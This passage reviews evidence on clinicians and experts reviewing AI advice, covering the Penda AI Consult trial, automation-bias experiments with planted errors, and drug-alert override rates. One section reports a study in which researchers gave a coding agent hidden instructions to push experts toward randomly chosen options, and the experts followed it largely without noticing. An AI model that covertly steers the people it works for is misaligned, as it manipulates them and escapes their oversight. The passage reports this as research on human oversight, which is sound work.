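*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports the independent test, a randomised trial of AI Consult with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients at Penda's clinics in 2025. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI supplied computing credits and technical advice for the tool but had no part in the analysis. Two of the researchers held stock options in Penda.

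A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 of the model's outputs that came with red alerts and rated 91.8% of them as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. AI Consult looks good by that measure, but the sample contained no green or yellow outputs, so it can't show how often the model failed to raise an alarm.

The officers' responses look much worse. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered 71.6% of all responses unjustified. It objected to 92% of those that didn't follow the advice and 85% of those that followed it partly, but to only 8% of those that followed it fully.

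The panel may have been too hard on the officers. Physicians who read a record afterwards can't always tell why someone followed only half of a recommendation. The clinic may not have had a recommended test, or the patient may not have been able to pay for it. In the earlier study, one clinician complained that the model flagged injections in red even after the notes showed the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down.

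A flow diagram in the trial's report shows what the officers did with advice of different quality. The table groups its counts.

| Panel's rating of the advice | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely or mostly safe | 180 | 532 | 206 | 918 |
| Neutral | 6 | 25 | 9 | 40 |
| Unsafe or inappropriate | 9 | 16 | 17 | 42 |

If only a refusal counts as a catch, the officers caught 17 of the 42 unsafe outputs, or 40%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 27% to 55%. The catch rate could be as high as 79% if every officer who partly followed unsafe advice left out the dangerous part, but the diagram doesn't show which parts they followed.

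The officers had some ability to tell good advice from bad, since they refused 40% of the unsafe outputs and 22% of the safe ones. But an output's safety seems to have made no difference to how often they followed it fully, which they did for 21% of the unsafe outputs and 20% of the safe ones.

These counts also allow a rough comparison with a clinic that automatically acted on every red alert. The officers refused 17 unsafe outputs and 206 safe ones. If more than about 8% of the refusals of safe outputs did as much harm as following an unsafe output would have, the refusals caused more harm than they prevented. Nobody measured that share. It might be low, because some red alerts concern gaps in the record, such as missing vital signs, and ignoring these may not hurt the patient. But it might also be well above 8%, since Penda reserved red for problems it considered critical.

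Officers with AI Consult wrote better treatment plans, even though they ignored much of its advice. Physicians reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits, and the odds of a higher rating for the treatment plan were 1.71 times as high with the tool (95% confidence interval 1.25 to 2.34). This result is compatible with the panel's disapproval, because following half of a good recommendation can still improve a poor plan.

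### Why the patients' results point both ways

The trial's main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. This included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, and suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers didn't.

After adjusting for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77), although from these unadjusted figures the tool seems to have made patients very slightly worse off.

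The likely reason is that the two groups of patients were spread differently across the clinics. The researchers randomised officers, not patients, and some officers saw far more patients than others. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at the clinics where most patients had the tool, the tool will look bad in the raw figures.

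An invented example with two clinics shows how this can happen:

| Invented clinic | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 8 of 200 (4%) | 30 of 1,000 (3%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 10 of 1,000 (1%) | 1 of 200 (0.5%) |
| Both together | 18 of 1,200 (1.5%) | 31 of 1,200 (2.6%) |

The tool reduces failures at both clinics, but the combined failure rate is higher with the tool because most of its patients are at the clinic with sicker people. The adjusted figure is therefore the better guide to the trial. The estimates for 14 of the 16 real clinics also favoured AI Consult, but this is weaker evidence than 14 separate results would be, because the method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average of all of them.

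Even the adjusted result doesn't establish a benefit. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.55 to 1.08, which means anything from a 45% reduction in the odds of treatment failure to an 8% increase. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, which was ambitious for a tool whose advice clinicians could ignore.

Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, gives another reason in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Many primary-care patients have conditions that get better by themselves, so even much better decisions may barely change how many recover. Deaths and hospital admissions would be better measures, but they are so rare in primary care that a trial could need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference.

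This is a serious practical problem for anyone who wants to judge AI only by patient outcomes. Although the trial was large for the field, its data on patient outcomes weren't enough to distinguish a useful tool from a useless one. Clinicians' decisions are a more sensitive measure, as the improvement in treatment plans shows. They also let an assessor see where good advice isn't followed.

### Two comparisons with opposite answers

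Older experiments with doctors, students or paid online workers had already found the pattern that appeared in the American trial. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. People with AI did better than people alone, by roughly 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by roughly 0.23.

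The same researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the results. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026) covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 results could support the second comparison, because most experimenters never tested the AI alone. The researchers' own checks of the AI agents' work were small. Still, the second gap has evidently persisted with more capable AI.

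A hospital deciding whether to give its doctors a model needs to compare doctors with AI to doctors alone. If it already has the model and is deciding whether a doctor should review every output, it needs to compare doctors with AI to AI alone. Advocates of AI tools can cite the favourable result from the first comparison, and critics of human review can cite the unfavourable result from the second, without disagreeing about the facts.

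Whether a reviewer helps depends heavily on whether the person or the AI is better at the task. In the 2024 analysis, the combination beat both the person and the AI working alone when the person was better (g = 0.46), but it did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with work by Cabrera and others, who gave people AI advice on several tasks. The AI was right 73% of the time on two of them, spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds. People got 55% of the hotel reviews right alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by always following it. They got 81% of the birds right alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to distrust the AI. That would explain the results, but the experiments didn't test it directly.

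These averages combine very different tasks, few of which resemble a doctor checking a dose. Most of the experiments also measured accuracy, quality or speed, so they provide little evidence about how well reviewers prevent rare disasters, which is often why they are there. A reviewer who makes a hundred plans slightly worse but stops one fatal overdose may well be worth having.

### Why radiologists gained nothing from a better reader

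An experiment with radiologists shows how a person can have useful knowledge, receive good advice and still not improve. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) had 227 radiologists estimate the probability of abnormalities on chest X-rays. Sometimes the radiologists also saw an AI's estimate, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers compared the radiologists' estimates with the pooled opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

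The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw the AI's estimates, they moved their own towards them, but on average they became no more accurate. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, did make them more accurate.

The average concealed gains and losses. Radiologists improved when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, and got worse when the AI was unsure. To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how a radiologist combines the two opinions:

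log odds after seeing the AI = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log odds before seeing it).

The odds are the probability that the abnormality is present divided by the probability that it is absent. Someone who combined the opinions perfectly would have both b and d equal to 1, and would count only what the AI added to their own reading. The estimates were 0.26 for b and 0.87 for d, so the radiologists gave the AI much less weight than their own opinion, which is the opposite of automation bias.

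People who give good advice too little weight lose some of its benefit, but they shouldn't do worse than they would without it. The harm came from a second mistake, which was that the radiologists treated the AI's opinion as independent of theirs, although both came from the same X-ray. If a faint shadow makes a radiologist suspicious and also leads the AI to report a 40% probability, the radiologist may count the shadow twice. When the AI's estimate was between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their own estimates, although correct reasoning would have lowered them.

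Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see the AI's estimate. The AI did better than radiologists when it was confident that nothing was wrong, and radiologists did better when it was uncertain. The AI dates from 2019 and read only the image, so the best way to divide the cases might be different with today's systems.

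### When a reviewer lowers the risk

Using a reviewer is less risky than acting on a model's advice automatically when the reviewer knows something the model doesn't and uses it to catch wrong outputs. The clinical history gave radiologists that kind of knowledge. A reviewer raises the risk when the model is usually right and the reviewer can't tell when it's wrong, because most of the advice the reviewer rejects will be good. The physicians in the American trial rejected good recommendations in this way, and the Kenyan officers probably did too.

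The same seems to apply when the reviewer is another AI. *First, do NOHARM* found that having one model revise another's advice helped only if the final model was strong. Results were also 2.6 percentage points better when models reviewed another model's answer than when they reviewed their own, presumably because two different models are less likely to miss the same errors.

Reviewers may get better at working with an AI if they are told whether their decisions were right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the studies in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 paper and finds that most experimenters never gave participants this feedback. People and AI tended to do better together in the experiments that did. AI explanations were associated with better results when participants also got feedback, and with worse results when they didn't.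 The reanalysis compares different experiments, so feedback may not be the cause.

With practice, Penda's clinicians who had the tool also made fewer decisions that the model flagged, even before they saw its feedback on a visit. The share of visits in which the model's first check was red fell from 45% to 35% among these clinicians, and stayed at 45–50% among those without the tool. But clinicians who learn only from the model's alerts won't learn to recognise the alerts that are wrong.

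## Do reviewers catch wrong outputs? Experiments on automation bias

The Kenyan clinical officers refused 40% of the unsafe advice in their trial, but that figure comes from only 42 outputs that happened to be wrong. Researchers can collect more data by deliberately adding errors to the outputs. People in these experiments usually follow many of these errors, though the share varies widely with the task and the kind of error. Researchers disagree about whether automation is to blame, or whether wrong advice from a colleague would mislead doctors just as easily.

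### Wrong suggestions on X-rays

In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious they look. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The researchers had simulated the system and made 12 of its 40 suggestions wrong. With a correct suggestion, the least experienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time and the most experienced 82%. With a wrong suggestion, those figures fell to about 20% and 46%.

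Experience helped considerably, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. However, the results compare wrong suggestions with correct ones, without a baseline of no suggestions. Correct suggestions may have raised the radiologists' accuracy to 82%, so part of the gap could be the loss of that benefit rather than harm from wrong suggestions. Sánchez reviews this experiment alongside a study of a different failure, in which readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI missed a cancer.

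Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were right 73% of the time. When the researchers added predictions from a deliberately biased model, accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points. They also tested showing clinicians which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced the model, which should have revealed that it was relying on something irrelevant. Accuracy was still 9.1 points lower than without AI, and the difference between the two falls could easily be due to chance.

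### An AI that gets worse while people use it

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, simulated an AI system that breaks down after working well. With the AI's help, 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. In the experiment, it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third ten, and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the researchers also showed a picture of a different recording from the one playing, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

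Participants' accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block the AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants were right only when they rejected the AI's answer. They therefore caught 58% of its errors, while random guessing would have caught 50%. Anyone who noticed that the AI was always wrong could have scored 100% by reversing its answers.

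Half the participants had to classify each recording before they saw the AI's answer, which gave the researchers an unaided score for the same people on the same recordings. That score didn't fall significantly between blocks, so fatigue and the mismatched pictures probably don't explain the decline. In the later blocks, participants' scores with the AI were lower than the unaided score. Skitka made the same kind of comparison with the monitoring task. The result here is good evidence that a failing AI can make a reviewer perform worse than they would with no AI.

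The participants didn't help much when the AI was working, either. In the first block, the AI was right 90% of the time, nine percentage points more often than the participants using it, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. From the second block on, they were right more often than the AI but less often than unaided physicians.

Only 6 of the 48 participants reported the decline without prompting. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 said it had become less reliable. Participants trusted the AI less by the end, but they also lost confidence in themselves. Those who had first classified the recordings alone became less sure of their unaided answers, although those answers were about as accurate as before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt their own hearing instead of the AI.

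In practice a doctor would also have the patient, the history and other test results, any of which could reveal an error. But the doctor would be busier, and the fault might be subtler than a drop to 0% within 40 recordings. The blocks always came in the same order, so the experiment can't show how people respond to an AI whose reliability goes up and down.

### Language models and surgical overlays

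Language models can present wrong answers in persuasive prose. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues studied physicians trained in AI who could choose whether to consult a model's advice. One group had access to error-free advice, while the other group's advice contained deliberate errors. The second group scored 14 percentage points lower.

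Training evidently didn't protect these physicians from bad advice, but the trial had no group without AI, so it can't show how they would have done alone. Suppose doctors would score 75% unaided, 85% with correct advice and 71% with partly wrong advice. The two AI groups would differ by 14 points, but doctors given partly wrong advice would score only 4 points lower than doctors working alone. Sánchez treats results from trials without the necessary comparison as signals for further research, which seems right here.

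Surgeons can also follow an error that is plain to see on a screen. In a 2026 experiment, 19 surgeons accepted 43 of 71 wrong overlays showing where to cut. If they rejected or corrected all the others, they caught 39% of the errors. Treating the 71 decisions as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 29% to 51%, but the real uncertainty is greater because each surgeon made several decisions.

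### When neither option is wrong

In all these experiments, a careful reviewer could hope to find the right answer, but much expert work involves choosing between reasonable options. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) tests what it describes as the usual assumption, that experts still make the decisions that matter when they delegate work to an AI agent.

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference (using data to work out what caused what) to analyse a fictional farming cooperative's advisory programme. The analysts worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They had to make four decisions about the method and then recommend either expanding the programme or ending it.

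The decisions listed in Turner's *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026) included whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, and whether to assess all the cooperative's members or only the farms that had enrolled. A coin flip selected one option for each decision, and hidden instructions told the agent to argue for it. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) adds that the agent had to stay honest and change its view if the data clearly contradicted it.

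The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time on the four method decisions. Because of the coin flips, that figure would have been about 50% if the agent had no influence. This means an analyst was 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative.

Some of this deference was probably reasonable. In 77% of decisions, the agent gave its view before the analyst had taken a position, and many analysts may not have had one. Accepting a competent assistant's suggestion isn't a mistake if two methods are equally defensible. More worryingly, analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed. The agent seems to have caused most of those switches, since its view raised the chance of switching by an estimated 53 percentage points.

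The agent's direct effect on the final recommendation was much smaller, at 17 percentage points, and could have been chance (p = 0.069). The method decisions may have mattered more than the agent's opinion at the end. In an exploratory analysis, the four coin flips for those decisions correctly predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. A reviewer who checked only the last step could therefore miss most of the agent's influence.

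The analysts' own accounts wouldn't have revealed the agent's influence. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. An organisation that asks staff how much they rely on AI could therefore get answers that are sincere but badly wrong.

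KIberblick lists several limitations. The researchers had instructed the agent to take sides. The study used only one task, and its data were synthetic. The analysts knew the methods but were new to the subject. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

An agent with no instructions to favour either side still chose the same five options in 91% of test runs. The coin flips gave different analysts different leanings, but if thousands of analysts used the same uninstructed agent, it could push most of them in the same direction. Colleagues who checked one another's work with that agent might find nothing unusual.

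This study has no catch rate because it had no wrong outputs to catch. Herdagdelen and colleagues point out that most research on overreliance assumes a known right answer. Without one, an assessor can still measure how much advice shifts decisions, as the influence score did in the London sepsis simulation, but needs some other reason to call the shift harmful.

### Is the automation to blame?

Zwaan and colleagues object that any wrong information misleads people, whatever its source. On this view, a radiologist who copies a wrong AI rating might just as easily copy one from a colleague. KIberblick similarly compares the analysts' behaviour to anchoring, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974. People's later judgements tend to shift towards the first number or opinion they hear, whether or not it comes from a computer.

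The objection applies to most of these experiments. The mammogram experiment and the trial by Qazi and colleagues compared correct AI advice with wrong AI advice, so neither can separate the effect of advice being wrong from the effect of it being automated. To do that, an experimenter would have to give two groups identical wrong advice and tell one group that it came from a person. There is some evidence that the source matters, since Goulas and colleagues found in a PNAS Nexus study that labelling advice as AI changed how experts intervened. But an AI label can also make people less deferential, and the radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues gave the AI's estimates too little weight.

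Part of the disagreement is about the term. In the original aviation sense, a doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis because nothing in the case suggests another is acting on bad information, not showing automation bias. The participants in the heart-sound experiment fit the original meaning better, because they could hear the recording and the unaided group's results showed how much people could learn from it. Even so, wrong answers from a fictitious colleague might have had the same effect.

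This dispute makes little difference to an estimate of how many harmful outputs get past reviewers. If a surgeon cuts in the wrong place after seeing an overlay, the patient is harmed just as much even if a colleague's sketch would have had the same effect. The dispute matters more when a hospital decides how to prevent such errors. If people trust AI too much because of its label or advertised accuracy, the hospital could change how it presents the system. If they follow almost any plausible suggestion, that would achieve little, and the hospital would have to reduce the number of wrong suggestions or show fewer of them.

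### Doctors who apparently didn't copy

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of automation bias in real consultations. The randomised trial covered 111 specialists and 2,069 patients at two hospitals in western China. About two-thirds of the patients spent around three and a half minutes with a chatbot called PreA before seeing a specialist, and the rest didn't use it. PreA asked about their symptoms and wrote a report suggesting diagnoses and tests, which the specialist read for about 15 seconds.

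The researchers then tested whether the specialists' notes for patients who had used PreA could be distinguished from their notes for other patients. The result was close to chance (F1 score 0.57, P = 0.81). Separate comparisons of history-taking, physical examinations, diagnoses, tests and treatment plans also found no significant differences. Tao and colleagues call this "compelling evidence" that doctors didn't directly adopt what the chatbot wrote.

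It is good evidence against wholesale copying. Expert raters also judged PreA's reports to be better than the doctors' notes, which would be strange if the doctors had pasted the reports in. But the test would miss copying if PreA usually suggested what the doctor would have written anyway. PreA's diagnoses matched the doctors' in about 67% of cases. They clearly disagreed in only 3% to 6%, depending on the part of the note, and the remaining notes were blank. Most specialists also said PreA was useful for their decisions, and 63 of those 72 valued its diagnostic suggestions, so they presumably used them in some way.

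The trial is even less informative about whether doctors catch errors, because the researchers didn't plant any or separately analyze the cases where PreA was wrong. If 5 of 100 reports were bad, a doctor who accepted all 100 would look much like one who rejected only the 5 bad ones, and the difference could easily disappear in an analysis of all the notes together.

### Do explanations help?

A useful remedy would make reviewers reject more wrong outputs without making them reject more good ones. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, which reports a trial of 72 physicians trained in AI, calls this trust calibration, or "matching scrutiny to LLM recommendation accuracy".

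Explanations should help reviewers catch wrong outputs, because reviewers who can see the reasoning can look for flaws in it. The best recent evidence for this comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases with scans. Some radiologists worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis in one of three formats: with little or no explanation, as a ranked list of five possibilities with short justifications, or with step-by-step reasoning.

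Radiologists who saw an AI model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors.

Their figures for wrong diagnoses don't support that conclusion well. When the model was wrong, radiologists who saw its reasoning adopted its diagnosis 30% of the time. Those who didn't see the reasoning did so 25% to 31% of the time, depending on whether the brief text accompanying the diagnosis was correct. So seeing the reasoning doesn't seem to have helped radiologists catch more errors.

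Part of the gain may have come from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 when it gave a diagnosis alone. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the step-by-step format had no significant advantage. However, its advantage remained in an analysis of all cases that adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. Explanations may therefore still be useful, perhaps by convincing radiologists to accept a correct diagnosis they would otherwise have dismissed.

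Radiologists adopted wrong diagnoses most often when they saw the ranked list. When the list's first diagnosis was wrong, they adopted it 63% of the time if the explanation was correct and 80% if it wasn't. This is surprising, because doctors learn to list alternatives to avoid settling on one diagnosis too soon. But the list put a wrong diagnosis first in 7 cases, while the diagnosis alone was wrong in 5, so the two formats didn't have the same set of errors. The list's extra errors may have been unusually plausible.

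One experiment used highlighted X-rays as explanations, and the other used written reasoning. Neither provides good evidence that an explanation helps a reviewer recognise a wrong output. A model that has made a mistake will often produce an explanation that supports the mistake.

### Does it help to decide first?

Another popular remedy is the human-first order, in which reviewers commit to a view before they see the AI's. Schlicker and colleagues expected this to help, so they had half their participants classify each heart sound on their own first.

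In the last block, when the AI was always wrong, participants who had decided first caught 52% of its errors, while those who saw its answer straight away caught 65%. With 24 people in each group, the published averages and standard deviations give a 95% confidence interval for the difference that runs from about 2 points in favour of deciding first to 27 points against it. The results don't establish that deciding first does harm, but they make a large benefit in that block unlikely.

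The analysts who worked with Claude Code provide some indirect support, since those who had already taken a position often abandoned it. Reviewers who form their own view can see that they disagree with the AI, but not which of them is right. A reviewer who believes the AI is 96% accurate has good reason to defer to it, even when the reviewer's first answer was correct.

The London sepsis doctors, who stopped 83% of the unsafe doses, had also made their own decision before seeing the recommendation. But the 83% is weak evidence that deciding first helps, because there was no comparison group that saw the recommendation straight away. An extreme dose is also suspicious in itself, whereas a reviewer can't tell from a disagreement between "normal" and "abnormal" alone who has made the mistake.

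Having doctors decide before they see the AI's answer might still be worth the extra time. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that it could help doctors keep their diagnostic skills. They also think that hospitals and developers may be better placed than individual doctors to detect malfunctions, because they can monitor many cases, and doctors' independent first answers would give them data to monitor.

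Suppose physicians working alone classify 75% of heart sounds correctly, whether or not the AI gets them right. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the two will disagree when exactly one of them is wrong:

0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.30.

When the AI is always wrong, the AI and the physician will disagree whenever the physician is right, which is 75% of the time. A hospital that counted disagreements would see them rise from 30% to 75% of cases, even if few of its physicians noticed the change. The hospital couldn't tell from the count whether the AI or the physicians had got worse, but it would have a reason to find out.

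### What planted errors reveal about practice

Catch rates differ so much between experiments that no single figure could serve as a general estimate.

| Experiment | Kind of error | Wrong outputs that reviewers resisted |
|---|---|---|
| London sepsis simulation | Extreme dose | 83% |
| Spitzer and colleagues, step-by-step reasoning | Wrong diagnosis | 70% |
| Spitzer and colleagues, diagnosis alone | Wrong diagnosis | 69–75% |
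| Schlicker and colleagues, last block | Wrong choice between two answers | 58% |
| Surgical overlays | Wrong place to cut | 39% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Wrong mammogram rating | 20–46% rated correctly |
| Spitzer and colleagues, ranked list | Wrong first diagnosis | 20–37% |

The rows measure slightly different things. For example, a radiologist can reject a wrong diagnosis but replace it with another wrong one, which wouldn't count as a success in the mammogram experiment. The types of errors also differ.

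Experimenters make wrong outputs frequent so that they can collect enough decisions about them in a short time. The last block of the heart-sound experiment produced 480 decisions about wrong outputs from 48 people in a single session. If only 1% of the outputs had been wrong, the researchers would have needed 48,000 decisions to get as many.

Frequent errors exaggerate the damage that the AI does overall. Three in ten suggestions were wrong in the mammogram experiment, so the least experienced radiologists' overall accuracy was

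0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 20% = 62%.

If only one suggestion in a hundred were wrong and the radiologists responded the same way, they would be right about 79% of the time. The experiment shows how radiologists perform when a suggestion is wrong, but a hospital also needs to know how often suggestions are wrong.

The radiologists probably wouldn't respond the same way in practice, though, because reviewers may check less when errors are rare. Experiments with frequent errors could therefore overestimate the catch rate. They could also underestimate it, because participants have no patient to examine and their carelessness harms nobody. Without data from practice, it is hard to tell which effect is larger.

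The format of the tasks is another limitation. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies of language models in diagnosis use static written cases or structured tasks. In a real consultation the doctor is still asking questions when the advice arrives, so a wrong suggestion could change which facts the doctor collects. Researchers who give every participant the same complete case can't observe this effect.

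Experiments are more reliable for comparing two versions of the same task. If deciding first doesn't help people catch obvious malfunctions in a quiet room, a hospital shouldn't assume it will help on a busy ward. The heart-sound experiment can support that modest conclusion even if its 58% figure doesn't apply to any hospital.

AI can improve overall results even if people sometimes follow its mistakes. Sánchez describes MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening with 105,934 women. Radiologists with AI support detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading, and were no more likely to raise a false alarm. This is consistent with the mammogram experiment, because a tool can help in hundreds of cases and mislead its users in a few. But a trial like MASAI doesn't measure how many of the AI's mistakes the radiologists corrected.

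There is some evidence from practice that people follow wrong outputs and that patients are harmed as a result. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of heart traces that software had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment with drugs for heart rhythm and blood clotting. Clinicians avoided the other three quarters of the errors, a better record than in most of the experiments, but the software was much older than today's AI and they could check the trace themselves.

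## What reviewers do in daily work: override rates, alert fatigue and loss of skill

Unlike experimenters, who plant the errors themselves, researchers studying a working hospital don't know in advance which outputs are wrong. They often start with how often clinicians override alerts, because the software records this automatically. Much of this research concerns drug-interaction alerts, which appear when a doctor prescribes a medicine that could react badly with another the patient takes.

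### Doctors dismiss most alerts

*Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), a meta-analysis of 16 articles, found a pooled override rate of 90% (95% confidence interval 85% to 95%). *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and found a lower pooled rate of 79.8%. Rates in single studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%, so neither average is a good estimate of the rate at any particular hospital.

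A high override rate doesn't show whether the doctors were wrong. In the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, researchers judged anywhere from 3.2% to over 90% of overrides inappropriate. Only five of the 44 studies assessed clinical outcomes, so there is little direct evidence on whether the overrides hurt anyone.

Two clinics can have the same override rate but very different safety. In an invented example, each clinic gets 1,000 alerts a year, of which 100 are right, meaning that the doctor should change the prescription, and 900 are wrong.

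| Invented clinic | Right alerts heeded | Right alerts overridden | Wrong alerts heeded | Wrong alerts overridden | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First clinic | 90 | 10 | 10 | 890 | 90% |
| Second clinic | 10 | 90 | 90 | 810 | 90% |

Doctors at the first clinic let 10 dangerous prescriptions through, compared with 90 at the second. The second clinic's doctors override 90% of both the right and the wrong alerts, so they do no better than chance at telling them apart. They also change 90 prescriptions that were fine.

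Researchers looking beyond the override rate usually ask what share of overrides were appropriate. This is an improvement, but it still makes the second clinic look better than it is, with 90% of its overrides appropriate, compared with 99% at the first. When most alerts are wrong, a doctor who dismisses all of them unread will usually be right. The share of correct alerts that doctors heed distinguishes the clinics much better (90% at the first, 10% at the second), but calculating it requires checking the heeded alerts too.

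### A Belgian hospital with a reassuring figure

At the University Hospitals Leuven, doctors who want to override an alert about a "very severe" drug interaction must type a reason and confirm it with a password. They still overrode 88.2% of 38,409 such alerts over two years, according to Van De Sijpe, Quintens and colleagues (2022), *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*.

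Pharmacists then reviewed 14,320 of the overrides and thought that only 453, or 3.2%, called for advice to the doctor. Most of the overrides seem to have been sensible. About half of all the alerts concerned two drugs that prevent blood clots and can cause dangerous bleeding if taken together. The software raised this alert whenever a doctor prescribed the two within seven days of each other, even when the doctor was switching the patient from one to the other. Pharmacists reviewed 8,159 overrides of this alert and found only 88 patients who were due to get both drugs together. The doctors accepted the pharmacists' advice in all 88 cases.

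Even so, the 3.2% doesn't show that the doctors were good at spotting the alerts that mattered. If the unreviewed overrides were similar, doctors wrongly dismissed about 1,070 alerts in total. They heeded 4,521. That means they heeded about 81% of the correct alerts if every alert they heeded was correct, but about 30% if only one in ten was. Pharmacists didn't review the heeded alerts, so the true figure could be anywhere in that range or lower.

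The second check caught errors that the first had missed. Doctors accepted 79.2% of the pharmacists' recommendations, which suggests that many agreed the override had been a mistake.

### How researchers judge an override

Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, studied 36 primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. The hospitals had already removed many unhelpful alerts from their system, and clinicians overrode 60% of the remaining alerts. To judge whether the overrides were justified, Slight and colleagues randomly selected eight from each of the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates, 496 in all.

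A panel that included a physician and a pharmacist checked each pair of drugs against published evidence and drug databases. The panel classed an override as inappropriate if the combination raised the risk of certain serious problems, such as a sharp fall in blood pressure from taking sildenafil with nitroglycerin. By this standard, 338 of the overrides (68.2%) were appropriate.

Clinicians who overrode an alert had to choose a reason, most often "will monitor as recommended". A pharmacist then read the patients' records to see whether they had done so. Slight and colleagues set a deadline for ordering the necessary test, such as three days for methotrexate and three weeks for the clotting test that goes with warfarin. Clinicians did the monitoring after only 43 of the 121 otherwise appropriate overrides in which they had promised it.

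The 68.2% seems generous because clinicians carried out the intended action in only 214 of the 338 appropriate cases. That means 43% of the 496 overrides were both appropriate and followed up. An evaluator who relied on the reasons in the software's log would have missed this.

The sample came from the clinicians who overrode most often, so the figures may not describe their colleagues. A second physician checked 80 of the records and agreed closely with the pharmacist (kappa 0.84) on whether clinicians had followed through, which is easier to agree on than whether the override was wise.

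Slight and colleagues found 32% of overrides inappropriate, ten times the Leuven figure. But their American panel mostly asked whether a combination of drugs was risky, while the Leuven pharmacists asked whether a particular patient's doctor needed advice. A risky combination can be the best choice for a patient whose doctor is watching closely. Differences like this between raters, rather than between doctors, probably explain some of the very wide range in O'Sullivan and colleagues' review.

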